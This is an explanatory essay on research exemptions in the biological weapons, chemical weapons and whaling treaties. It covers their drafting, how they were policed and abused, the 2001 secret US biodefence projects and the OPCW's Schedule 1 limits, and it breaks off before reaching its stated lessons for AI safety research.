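# Research exemptions in weapons and conservation treaties, how they were policed and abused, and what they suggest for AI safety research

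## What research exemptions are and why treaties contain them

A research exemption is a treaty clause that permits otherwise forbidden activities for research. A government that has renounced biological weapons may still grow dangerous bacteria to test a vaccine, and one that has renounced chemical weapons may make a little nerve agent to test its gas masks. Under the whaling convention, a government may license its nationals to kill whales for science in waters where the convention allows no commercial catch. Permitted and forbidden work often need the same materials and skills, so much of a ban's practical strength depends on the exemption's wording and on who monitors its use.

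Proposals to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) have revived interest in research exemptions. Some would halt or confine the development of more capable systems but still allow AI safety research, meaning work to make AI systems understandable, controllable or harmless. That allowance is in effect a research exemption. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons about AI in five arms control and export control arrangements, including the biological and chemical weapons treaties.

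### Why a ban leaves room for research

The plainest reason for research exemptions is defence. Nobody can be sure that a nerve agent detector or antidote works without at some point testing it with the agent. Banning even that would leave an honest state defenceless against a dishonest one. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* therefore preserves every state's right to research, develop and produce means of protection, including alarms, protective equipment, decontaminants and antidotes. The case is stronger for disease, because hospitals and veterinary laboratories must handle dangerous microbes whether or not anyone is building a weapon. Both arguments justify samples, but they get weaker as the quantities grow.

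The whaling convention rests on a different argument, that nobody can manage a stock without data about it. Its drafters wanted to conserve whales so that whaling could continue. The Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) reproduces the text, which requires changes to the catch rules to be based on scientific findings. The article that creates the research exemption also describes continuous biological data as "indispensable to sound and constructive management". That passage concerns data from factory ships and land stations, collected from whales that the industry was killing anyway. Once commercial catches stopped, the supply of data shrank, and research permits became one of the few lawful ways to obtain fresh carcasses.

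In 2003, a majority of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted the *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit*, which notes that few alternatives to lethal study existed in 1946. It asserts that non-lethal techniques now usually give better data at lower cost. Governments that whale for research dispute this, but the resolution does identify a general hazard of exemptions, which can stay in force after the reasons for them have lapsed.

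Treaties also contain research exemptions to persuade states to sign. This reason is harder to document, because treaties do not record the drafts that states refused to sign, but the texts offer some evidence. The OPCW's text of the chemical treaty requires parties to implement it without hampering economic or technological development, and it affirms their right to do research with chemicals. Parties to the biological treaty promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful purposes. Wasil and colleagues count the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry among the benefits that draw states in. They also report that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological treaty over concerns about proprietary information. States protect the freedom that treaties leave them to do peaceful work, and a treaty that left them none would probably have had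 far fewer members.

### The three main treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs guide *Biological Weapons Convention*, it was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction; the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins, except in types and quantities that they can justify for "prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes", as quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty had 190 parties by the end of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute survey *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

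No organisation inspects those parties. A small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva serves them, and they meet every five years to review the treaty. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001, and a working group is now preparing proposals for the next review conference, in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says the treaty lacks formal verification but has played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread.

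States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1972 to 1992 and opened it for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. It entered into force in 1997. It forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and it treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are research, medicine, industry, farming, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which have little or no peaceful use. The OPCW, which has 193 member states and its own inspectors, oversees the treaty.

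The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, dated 2 December 1946, set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member government has one vote. The IWC can change the catch rules by a three-quarters majority, but a government that objects in time is exempt from the change. In 1982 the IWC set commercial catch limits at zero, with exceptions for aboriginal whaling and for research, as *Australia v. Japan*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, explains. The research exception had been in the convention from the start. Article VIII lets any member government grant its nationals special permits to kill whales for scientific research, and it exempts whaling under a valid permit from the rest of the convention.

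### Seven choices behind any exemption

Whoever drafts an exemption has to settle seven matters: what it is for, how much it allows, where the work may happen, who gives permission, what the parties report, who checks, and what happens if the exemption is abused. Leaving any of these unsettled usually favours the party that wants to do the work.

Most drafts state the purpose first because it is the reason for the clause. Under both weapons treaties, the same material is lawful or unlawful depending on what it is for, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The test covers substances that nobody had invented when the treaty was written, but outsiders cannot see an intention. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, guidance from India's national authority for the chemical treaty, explains that the treaty ties intention to types and quantities to "protect against abuse of the intent element".

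A drafter can limit the amount with a standard ("no more than the purpose justifies") or with a fixed quantity cap. A standard can adapt as the science changes, but it leaves the parties arguing about how much the research needs. A cap gives inspectors something to measure, but a laboratory may come to treat it as an allowance. Restricting the place also makes a breach easier to prove. If a state may make a chemical only at one declared site, production anywhere else is a breach, and nobody has to prove a motive.

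The other choices divide power between the party doing the work and everyone else. An exemption is self-licensing if the party that benefits from it also decides whether it applies. Declarations, which are reports to a treaty body, can be made before the work starts, while others still have time to object, or only afterwards. Checking can mean reading these declarations or inspecting the facility. The penalty for abuse may fall on a laboratory or a government, or there may be no penalty.

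The table compares the treaties on these seven points. For the chemical treaty, it covers only Schedule 1 chemicals, whose rules are in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Choice | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention (Schedule 1) | Whaling convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prophylactic, protective or other peaceful | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Scientific research |
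| Amount | What the purpose justifies; no figure | What the purpose justifies, and at most 1 tonne per state | Whatever number the permit-issuing government sets |
| Place | No limit | A single small-scale facility, with listed smaller exceptions | No limit |
| Permission | No treaty procedure; left to each state | The state approves its own declared facilities | The whalers' own government |
| Reporting | Yearly report on the previous year | Facility designs, yearly results and plans, advance notice of transfers | Proposed permits in advance, granted permits at once, results yearly |
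| Checking | No inspectorate | OPCW inspectors and instruments on site | The IWC's Scientific Committee reviews and comments |
| Abuse | Consultation; request for a UN Security Council investigation | Suspension of rights; collective measures; referral to the UN | Each government prosecutes its own whalers |

All three treaties leave permission to national governments. A state approves its own Schedule 1 facility much as a government licenses its own whalers, so self-licensing alone cannot explain why one exemption is tight and another loose. The chemical treaty also limits quantities, requires states to declare where the work is done, and provides for inspections. Before a new facility starts work, the state must agree detailed inspection procedures with the OPCW.

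The biological treaty has a purpose test much like the chemical one but almost no way to check compliance. Its parties must submit a report by 15 April each year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, which adds that a late report is much better than none. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes these reports as a promising substitute for the verification system the treaty lacks, but points to low participation and doubts about the reports' completeness and accuracy.

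Penalties are the weakest part of every column. The chemical treaty has the longest list of penalties, and its members have used it, though the consequence was mild for so grave a breach. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria lost certain rights under the treaty after using chemical weapons and failing to comply with OPCW inspections. The whaling convention relies on governments to prosecute offenders, which makes little sense for a research hunt, because the government that would prosecute also issued the licence. When the Commission later declared that research hunts would need its approval, The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* noted that the Commission had no power to enforce this.

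### Three ways an exemption fails

Cover is the use of a permitted purpose to hide or excuse a forbidden activity. For example, an agriculture ministry might open an institute for cattle vaccines. The main building makes vaccine and is open to visitors, while a second building, labeled cold storage on the site plan, grows the same microbe for the army. The declared purpose was false from the day the institute opened, but the vaccine work makes the military work harder to detect because it explains the staff, equipment and deliveries. Inspectors would probably need access to the second building, or testimony from someone who has worked there, to establish what it is used for.

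A breakout is a rapid move from permitted work to the forbidden activity, using skills or stocks that the exemption allowed. Suppose a country runs a small laboratory for testing gas masks, declares every gram of agent and passes every inspection for fifteen years. War then threatens, and a new government gives the 90 days' notice that the chemical treaty requires for withdrawal. By the time the notice expires, the laboratory's chemists are setting up a factory. Inspectors may find no violation before a breakout like this because there was none. No treaty in the table limits what people know, though a quantity cap gives some protection by keeping the starting stock small.

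The third failure happens more slowly, as a real research programme grows beyond what its questions need. Say a fisheries institute takes 50 whales a year to learn the age at which they breed, and sells the meat to help pay for the ship. After six years the institute has its answer, but it also has a crew, a processing contract and a budget line, so it adds a question about diet and asks for 200 whales, then 400. It publishes papers throughout, and its scientists believe in the work. No single year's request looks like fraud, and an inspector who counted the carcasses would find that the catch matched the permit. Stopping this growth requires someone with the authority to decide that the research no longer justifies the catch, and Article VIII gives that authority to the government that issues the permits.

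Outsiders can find it hard to tell real growth in research from cover for another activity, and much of the quarrel over Japanese whaling has been about which it was. A 2003 IWC resolution reported that more than 7,500 whales had been killed under special permits since the ban on commercial whaling took effect, and that Japan's hunts produced over 3,000 tonnes of edible products a year, which were sold commercially. Critics regarded the hunts as commercial whaling labelled as science. The International Court of Justice ruled on narrower grounds in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). It accepted that Japan's Antarctic programme could broadly count as scientific research, but held that the evidence did not show its design and implementation to be reasonable for its stated aims. The court therefore ruled, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside the exemption.

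## Defining the permitted purpose under the Biological Weapons Convention

The research exemption in the Biological Weapons Convention is one phrase in Article I, and the treaty defines none of the words in it. The article's first paragraph forbids states to develop or hold biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The second paragraph, in the text that the National Academies reprint, extends the ban to weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". The second paragraph has no phrase about peaceful purposes, and in 2001 that difference became central to a dispute over secret American research.

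### The wording of Article I

The convention's list of banned activities leaves out research, although Britain had proposed including it. In 1968 a British working paper called for a ban on research aimed at producing biological weapons. It also proposed giving civil health authorities access to any research likely to arouse suspicion, and opening that work to international investigation. A British draft treaty of July 1969 kept the ban on research "aimed at production". The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left out the word "research", as Leitenberg recounts in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*.

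The omission matters less for work with live microbes, because a laboratory cannot experiment on an agent without acquiring or retaining it, which already requires a permitted purpose. It matters more for computer models, tests with harmless stand-ins, and knowledge in general. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (Enemark, 2006) mentions that the Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smallpox release. The simulations broke no rule, though one of the scientists said that in the wrong hands such work would be a "terrorist recipe".

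The earliest step the convention bans is development, and states have never agreed where research ends and development begins. The US National Science Foundation counts designing a prototype as development, but its definition has no force under the treaty. The convention doesn't list use among the banned activities, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the parties declared in 1996 that using biological weapons violates it.

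The words "types and in quantities" mean that a state must be able to justify both what it holds and how much. A strain with an obvious medical use becomes unlawful if a state grows far more of it than medicine needs, but there is no set limit. The US Defense Department told the *Washington Post* in 2002 that it set no quantity thresholds for its agents, though it described the amounts as generally small. One specialist cited by Leitenberg thought that finding 50 or 100 pounds would definitely indicate an offensive programme. Much defensive work needs only a tiny fraction of that, so a very wide range of quantities is open to argument.

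The words "no justification" favour the state that holds the agent. Read literally, they ban only holdings that have no peaceful reason at all. The British draft of 1969 was worded slightly more strictly, requiring an "independent peaceful justification", which suggests a reason that could justify the holding without any military one.

"Protective" seems to have been a late addition to Article I. An earlier draft, in the US diplomatic papers published as *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, has only "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes". The extra word widened the exemption by making it much easier to include military masks, detectors and shelters. The drafters also strengthened the ban by adding two phrases. One commits states "never in any circumstances" to do what Article I forbids, and the other applies the ban to toxins whatever their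 origin or method of production. The UN General Assembly adopted the result on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, according to Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.

### Why the drafters used a purpose test, and what it costs

The convention uses a purpose test instead of a list of forbidden microbes or a fixed cap on quantities. A list would have restricted hospitals and vaccine makers, which need many of the same organisms as a weapons programme, and it would have gone out of date. *Biological Threat Assessment* (Tucker 2004) explains the purpose test as an attempt to keep technological change from overtaking the treaty. Making vaccine for thousands of people can require growing a pathogen in bulk, while testing a detector takes very little, so a cap high enough for a vaccine factory would be far too high for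 a detector laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention later used the same purpose test but added lists of chemicals and a cap on the most dangerous ones.

The choice has lasted well. Genetic engineering had hardly begun when states signed the convention, and nobody has had to amend Article I to cover it. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) makes the same point about pathogens designed with AI and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Anything made this way is still a biological agent and is unlawful without a peaceful justification.

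The drawback of a test based on purpose is that identical experiments can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk complained that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, and that this invited abuse and concealed it. Tom Dashiell, a Defense Department official, replied that a better definition "would be extremely difficult - if not impossible - to develop". Leitenberg, who had studied the question since 1970, came close to agreeing. He found that people judged research largely by what they already believed about the national programme around it, and he admitted that this was circular.

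Two episodes in Leitenberg's account illustrate the circle. Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto examined 329 biotechnology projects that the Pentagon funded between 1980 and 1986 and picked out 86 as the most explicitly offensive. They classed 23 of these as potentially useful for defeating vaccines. A biodefence manager would answer that somebody has to find out whether a vaccine can be defeated. Leitenberg could not establish what criteria they used. In 2001 a German group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German army's medical laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because one of them held an antibiotic-resistant tularemia strain. The strain had come from a Swedish defence laboratory, and its resistance genes were routine markers for tracking bacteria.

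Each state applies the test to itself first. The United States began doing so before the treaty existed. When President Nixon gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, a White House memorandum confined the remaining work to defence but allowed research into any offensive aspects "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required", without specifying which research that meant. A second memorandum, in December 1975, permitted work on masks, filters, detectors and decontamination, along with "vulnerability studies". Tucker points out that it did not authorise anyone to create new pathogens or weapon techniques to assess a threat. In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, commander of the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, went further, telling a Senate committee that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or more stable, or to help spread them.

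Tucker found that each American agency was responsible for policing its own compliance with the treaty. The Defense Department's review group did not answer to the State Department, which leads on the interpretation of arms control treaties. Self-licensing therefore extended from the government as a whole to individual offices, whose budgets depended on whether their work was judged compliant.

### Three secret American projects

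On 4 September 2001 Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) disclosed three secret projects in a *New York Times* report, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. The White House acknowledged a secret programme that day and called it purely defensive, according to RFE/RL (2001). Enemark cautions that the reporters' work appears to be the only public source that names the three projects.

The CIA began a project called Clear Vision in 1997 to learn how well a small Soviet-designed bomb could spread germs. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy these bomblets. Its spies failed to obtain one, so it had a replica built and tested with harmless substitutes for the germs. Intelligence officials said the device lacked a fuse and other parts and could not have worked as a weapon.

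Bacchus was a Pentagon project to find out whether someone could buy commercially available equipment and use it to build and run a small germ factory without leaving signs that an intelligence service could detect. Its staff built the plant in the Nevada desert and produced about two pounds of harmless bacteria.

Jefferson began after Russian scientists published work on a modified anthrax strain that overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon wanted to know whether the strain would also defeat the different vaccine that American soldiers were receiving. Russia promised a sample but never sent one, so the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate the strain, making no more than one gram. This was still a plan when the story appeared, and Leitenberg dates the Pentagon's final approval to mid-October 2001. He adds that the army's own biodefence laboratory had earlier declined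 to repeat the Russian work because it might infringe the treaty.

The government defended the projects by citing their purpose. A senior official called them all "fully consistent" with the convention and necessary to protect Americans from a growing danger. Another told the *Times* that the treaty allowed research on both microbes and germ munitions for "protective or defensive purposes". That paraphrase goes further than the text, which mentions protective purposes only in the paragraph on agents and toxins.

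Critics based their case against Clear Vision on this gap. Enemark argues that "designed", in the second paragraph, refers to how an object is engineered, whatever its owner means to do with it. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, a state may not build a germ bomb even to study it. A State Department official had made a similar argument inside the government, and a colleague put it more bluntly, saying "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb." One reply is that a replica built for a test, without a fuse, is not itself designed for hostile purposes. But a state could use that argument to develop every component of a weapon separately, and the critics say the second paragraph is unconditional to prevent this.

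Statements by James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, support both sides. Enemark cites him for the view that the drafters never meant to legitimise delivery devices built for defence. Yet in 2001 Leonard told Miller and colleagues that research on munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics, and called the secret work, as described to him, "foolish, but not illegal". American law may have encouraged the looser view, because the 1990 federal statute on biological weapons exempts delivery systems held for protective or other peaceful purposes, while Article I does not.

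The legality of the other two projects is less clear. Bacchus made a harmless product in a modest quantity, but the plant needed only a dangerous microbe to become a working weapons factory, and Enemark considers its legality questionable at best. He finds Jefferson the easiest to defend because it would copy a known strain to check a countermeasure, but he still doubts whether any military effort to make anthrax resist a vaccine can count as peaceful.

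Secrecy did at least as much damage as the legal arguments. The United States had left all three projects out of its yearly declarations under the convention, after years of presenting those declarations as a model for others. Some American officials conceded that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same. Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that foreign governments said little, even though the disclosures came only weeks after the United States had rejected an inspection protocol for the treaty. Leitenberg records brief statements of support from Germany and Australia and mild, oblique criticism from Iran and China. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the story and soon crowded it out of the news. One European official worried that the affair would make it much easier for other states to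 pass off their own work as biodefence.

### Studying a threat by creating it

After Jefferson, which would have reproduced something that already existed, the next dispute was over pathogens that nobody was known to have made. American spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million to about $7.6 billion in the 2005 budget, following the anthrax letters that killed five people in autumn 2001. Part of the money went to a new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which was to study threats in the laboratory. In February 2004 its deputy director, George Korch, gave a talk that listed genetic engineering and new delivery methods among the planned subjects. He summarised the tasks as ranging from acquiring and growing agents to packaging and dispersing them. Enemark remarks that the same words would describe an offensive programme. Leonard was now among the critics,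 and co-wrote a response to Korch's talk, *Biodefense crossing the line* (2004), with Leitenberg and Spertzel.

Supporters of the work argued that defences take years to develop, so waiting for an enemy to reveal a new agent could be disastrous. Gerald Parker, a Department of Homeland Security official, said the centre would not make organisms more dangerous for "what-if" studies, but might have to test defences if validated information indicated that somebody else had done so. An experiment at Saint Louis University shows how hard that limit is to keep. In 2003 government-funded scientists repeated a published Australian modification of mousepox, a virus that does not infect people. The work had real defensive value, because they found a combination of drugs that worked against the modified virus in mice. They later applied the same technique to cowpox, which does infect people, and justified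 this as a way of exploring what terrorists might do.

Tucker thought the whole approach mistaken. The terrorists he knew of had only rudimentary skills, and defenders who try to guess what an enemy will invent tend to assume that the enemy thinks as they do. New strains could also leak, most likely through a trusted insider. Rival states cannot see intentions, so they react to capabilities. A defensive experiment in one country may prompt a matching one in another, and an arms race can begin even if both governments are honest about their aims. Tucker wanted the president to renounce creating more dangerous microbes for threat assessment. He would have allowed rare exceptions, with presidential authorisation, to test existing drugs and vaccines against strains that other countries had already made.

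His cost-benefit argument is strongest against speculative work. It is weaker where a hostile state has real expertise, because outsiders may learn of a new agent only after someone has used it. Instead, he proposed broad-spectrum drugs and a faster system for developing treatments, which would help against many threats without anyone having to create them first.

### Tests for telling defence from offence

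Because intent can't be observed directly, officials and critics have looked for outward signs of it. One is a stated need. Susan Wright, quoted by Enemark, argues that a state has no reasonable justification for developing an engineered cowpox strain, for example, without evidence of a threat from one. Another sign is the amount of material, which is the easiest to measure, but there is no agreed figure to compare it with.

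In 1989, Huxsoll proposed to Congress a scheme for distinguishing vaccine research from weapons research by where the work is heading. He said the two use much the same techniques at the basic stage and then diverge. Vaccine developers try to weaken or kill the microbe, while weapon makers try to strengthen it, grow it in huge quantities and find ways to deliver it. The scheme works well for an ordinary vaccine project but is hard to apply to a project like Jefferson, which would have strengthened a microbe to test a vaccine.

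Several veterans of the British, American, Swedish and Russian programmes told Leitenberg that openness mattered most, and that a defensive laboratory should be able to show any foreign visitor what it does. Officials objected that full disclosure would reveal American weaknesses to enemies. Tucker suggested declaring every project, including classified ones, but leaving out sensitive technical detail, and he proposed joint studies with allied countries. He also wanted people outside the agency doing the work to review it, through a board drawn from several departments and through reports to the intelligence committees of Congress.

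The table applies the five tests to the 2001 projects, using what is publicly known.

| Test | Clear Vision | Bacchus | Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Fairly good: a country was reportedly trying to buy the bomblets | Weak: a general fear of terrorists and hostile states | Good: a published strain, though no report of a weapon |
| Amount | Hard to apply to a device; the germs were harmless stand-ins | Passes: about two pounds, all harmless | Passes: one gram or less |
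| Openness | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fit with a defensive product | Indirect: knowledge of how an attack would spread | Indirect: knowledge of how to spot a hidden factory | Direct: a check on a vaccine already in use |
| Outside review | Partial: several departments, after work had begun | Fails: the White House did not know of it | Partial: Pentagon lawyers, with White House approval pending |

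Jefferson does best on the five tests and Bacchus worst, but the legal ranking is different, and Enemark considers Clear Vision the most likely breach. The rankings differ because all five tests check for a defensive purpose, while on the strict reading of the second paragraph no purpose can excuse a delivery device, so Clear Vision could have passed every test and still been unlawful.

Checklists of physical signs do not settle such cases either. In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center compared weapons plants with legitimate facilities on about forty points, including military funding, heavy security and air systems that keep germs in. Leitenberg thought the list separated a weapons plant from a commercial one quite well. However, a military biodefence laboratory would show many of the same signs for good reasons.

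### Reading the clause more strictly, or making intent visible

Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, argues that the words "no justification" create a loophole in Article I. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Raxter argues that the ordinary meaning lets a state escape the ban by offering any justification, however minor. She proposes an "evolutive" reading, in which the meaning of a clause can change with the later practice of the parties. She surveys how states now regulate laboratory safety and security, and argues that this practice supports a stricter reading of Article I.

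The treaty's preamble supports her argument, since it declares that states are determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using biological agents as weapons. The appeal to practice is less secure. Rules on containment and locked freezers show that governments want dangerous microbes handled carefully, but they are much weaker evidence of which purposes justify having them. American practice since the late 1990s arguably supports a looser reading. Because no inspectorate applies Article I to laboratories, a stricter interpretation would bind mainly the states that chose to adopt it.

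Others want to change the text or add to it. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a student and early-career competition paper, argues that new technology is outpacing the definition and would expand it to include damage to infrastructure and threats that combine biology with computing. In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, Giordano (2025) says the broad purpose test has helped the treaty survive scientific change but turns modern disputes into arguments about interpretation. He would keep the general ban and add an annex, updated on a schedule, that lists agreed signs of suspicious activity. The parties could work from this list, but the ban would still cover activity not on it.

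Bijl and colleagues would keep the definition as it is. They concede that intent is hard to prove and that a broad definition leaves states room to disagree about what counts as a weapon. Their example is Cuba's 1996 accusation that the United States had spread a crop pest. Denmark and the Netherlands said that the treaty did not cover insects. Bijl and colleagues propose scoring laboratories on four things that outsiders can observe: technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency. The scores place each laboratory in one of four tiers, and the worst tier could justify an investigation without proof of a hostile purpose.

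This should make it easier to raise concerns, since a poor score is not an accusation of building weapons. But it also mixes safety with intent, as Bijl and colleagues acknowledge. A careless university laboratory could score worse than a weapons laboratory with trained staff and complete paperwork. The proposal to average the four scores adds to the problem, because a secret project could use excellent safety procedures to offset its failure on transparency, the one test that all three American projects failed.

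## Limiting amounts and places under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a purpose test too, but for Schedule 1 chemicals its drafters added limits that an inspector can physically measure. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, the mustard agents, and two natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin. The limits are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, the technical attachment that governs declarations and inspections. They allow a state one main production site, one smaller site for defensive work and any number of small civilian sites, and they exempt the smallest laboratories from reporting to the OPCW.

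### The ladder of amounts and sites

In the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the highest limits apply to each state as a whole. A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year, whether it makes them, receives them from another state or withdraws them from old weapons stocks.

Each limit prevents something the other would allow. Under the yearly limit alone, a state could stockpile ten tonnes over a decade by adding one tonne a year. A state bound only by the limit on stocks could make and use many tonnes a year, which would keep a factory running and its staff practised. If a state starts January with 700 kilograms, it can add 300 immediately. If its laboratories then use 800, the stock limit would let it add another 800, but the yearly limit allows only 700. States are not entitled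 to the full amounts, so one that needs 2 kilograms to test masks breaks the rule by keeping 50.

At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The treaty also forbids the facility from using production lines designed to run continuously. These rules restrict production capacity, which the tonne limits do not. A state could hold 200 kilograms of agent while owning a plant that could make 200 tonnes, and in a breakout the plant would matter far more than the stock. Inspectors can also check vessels more easily than output, because the vessels remain at the site.

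The treaty requires states to destroy or convert their chemical weapons factories, so its definition of such a factory, reproduced by NACWC, has to exclude the single small-scale facility by name.

There are three exceptions to the single-site rule, and the table sets them out below the main facility.

| Type of site | Permitted purposes | Yearly production | Sites per state | Declared and inspected? |
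|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Up to the national limit of 1 tonne | One | Yes |
| Second protective site | Protective | Up to 10 kg | One | Yes |
| Other approved sites | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg each | No limit | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No limit | No |

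The lowest tier spares ordinary science and medicine a good deal of paperwork. Doctors treat some cancers with a nitrogen mustard that is on Schedule 1, and food laboratories use saxitoxin to check shellfish. The rules on transfers show how easily a fixed limit can restrict such work. Before one state sends another any Schedule 1 chemical, both must give the OPCW 30 days' notice, and the receiver may not pass the chemical on to a third state. Members later added an exception that lets states transfer up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use if they give notice by the time of the transfer.

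Defence laboratories get no such exemption. To make even 1 gram of nerve agent for testing a mask, a state must use its main facility or its one 10-kilogram protective site, and inspectors can visit both. A university toxicologist can make 99 grams without anyone having to tell the OPCW. This focuses scrutiny on military work, where research is most likely to be a cover for weapons development. But the state chooses how to label the work, so an army could avoid these controls on small amounts by calling an experiment toxicology instead of protection.

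Part VI also does not limit the number of small laboratories. Fifty of them making 90 grams a year each would produce 4.5 kilograms, none of which the state would have to declare. That amount would count towards the state's one-tonne limit, but nobody outside the country would have the figures to add up.

### How a site comes under inspection

A state that wants to open a new facility must tell the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins. For the main facility, it supplies the exact location, diagrams, an equipment inventory and a detailed technical description. The state and the OPCW agree on inspection procedures beforehand in a contract called a facility agreement. Inspectors then make an initial visit to compare the building with its description and check the vessels. Later changes to the site need another 180 days' notice.

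Members took years to settle the details. The treaty gave its original members 180 days to conclude facility agreements based on a common model, but the model itself, OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998), was not approved until about 19 months after the treaty took effect. The treaty also called for guidelines on how often and how closely to inspect. Members adopted OPCW's *Guidelines for the Number, Intensity, Duration, Timing and Mode of Inspections* (2012) in the treaty's sixteenth year. The drafters had not included a separate procedure for a state that wants to close its single facility and open another. OPCW's *Guidelines for Verification of Cessation of Activities at Closed Schedule 1 Facilities* (2018) covers that case, including how inspectors confirm that work at the old site has stopped.

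Once a site is running, the state files two declarations a year. The first is due 90 days before the year starts and lists each chemical the site expects to make, how much, and why. The second is due within 90 days of the year's end. For the main facility, it covers the amounts made and the methods, the listed ingredients, what the site used and for what purpose, every shipment within the country, the largest amount stored during the year, and the amount left at the end. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* shows that Britain filed its report on 2024 in March 2025, a report on its chemical defence programme in April, and its Schedule 1 plans for 2026 in August.

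Inspectors can use these figures to calculate how much of an agent a site should have left. Suppose a site starts the year with 3 kilograms, makes 5, ships 1 to another laboratory and uses 4 in tests. It should have 3 left. If the inspectors find 2.5, somebody has to account for the missing half kilogram. The least certain figure is the 4 kilograms used, because nobody can weigh a chemical that no longer exists and inspectors depend largely on the laboratory's own records. In the OPCW's template for inspection reports (2016), inspectors separate the values they measured from those they took from records. They also state whether they counted every container or only some, and how they chose which to count.

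Inspectors give little warning. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* (2021), the government gets 72 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country for a first visit to a Schedule 1 site, and 24 hours' notice for a routine one. Ordinary chemical plants get 120 hours.

### Amounts at the main site, need and diversion at the others

Inspectors have a narrower task at the main facility than at the 10-kilogram sites. At the main facility, their stated aim is to verify that the state has declared its production correctly and, in particular, that the total does not exceed 1 tonne. At the 10-kilogram sites, they must also verify that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals other than those declared, that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", and that nobody has diverted the chemicals to another use.

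This can lead to the odd result that inspectors must question a small quantity but not a much larger one. Suppose a state makes 900 kilograms of nerve agent at its main facility and declares all of it as protective. The site passes inspection because the amount matches the declaration and is under a tonne. At the state's second protective site, which makes 9 kilograms, the inspectors must ask whether testing masks and detectors requires that much. The general rule that a state must justify its quantities still covers the 900 kilograms. But Part VI does not list that judgement among the inspectors' aims at the main site, so other governments would probably have to raise the matter.

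A likely reason is that the smaller sites are exceptions to the single-site rule, and a state that asks for an exception has more to explain. The drafters may also have thought that a hard cap at the main site made it less urgent to argue about need there. Assessing need is harder than weighing a stock, but OPCW staff see declarations from about two dozen states and could notice if one state used ten times as much agent as the others for similar tests.

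Governments that remain suspicious can ask for consultations or demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, on another member's territory. No government requested a challenge inspection in 2024, according to the OPCW's report on that year (OPCW, 2025).

### The sites today

Twenty-four states had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities between them at the end of 2024, so most had only one. OPCW inspectors visited 11 of the 28 that year. The table compares Schedule 1 facilities with the other chemical sites the OPCW inspects, using figures from the same report. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals with wider industrial uses, and the last row covers plants that make other organic chemicals.

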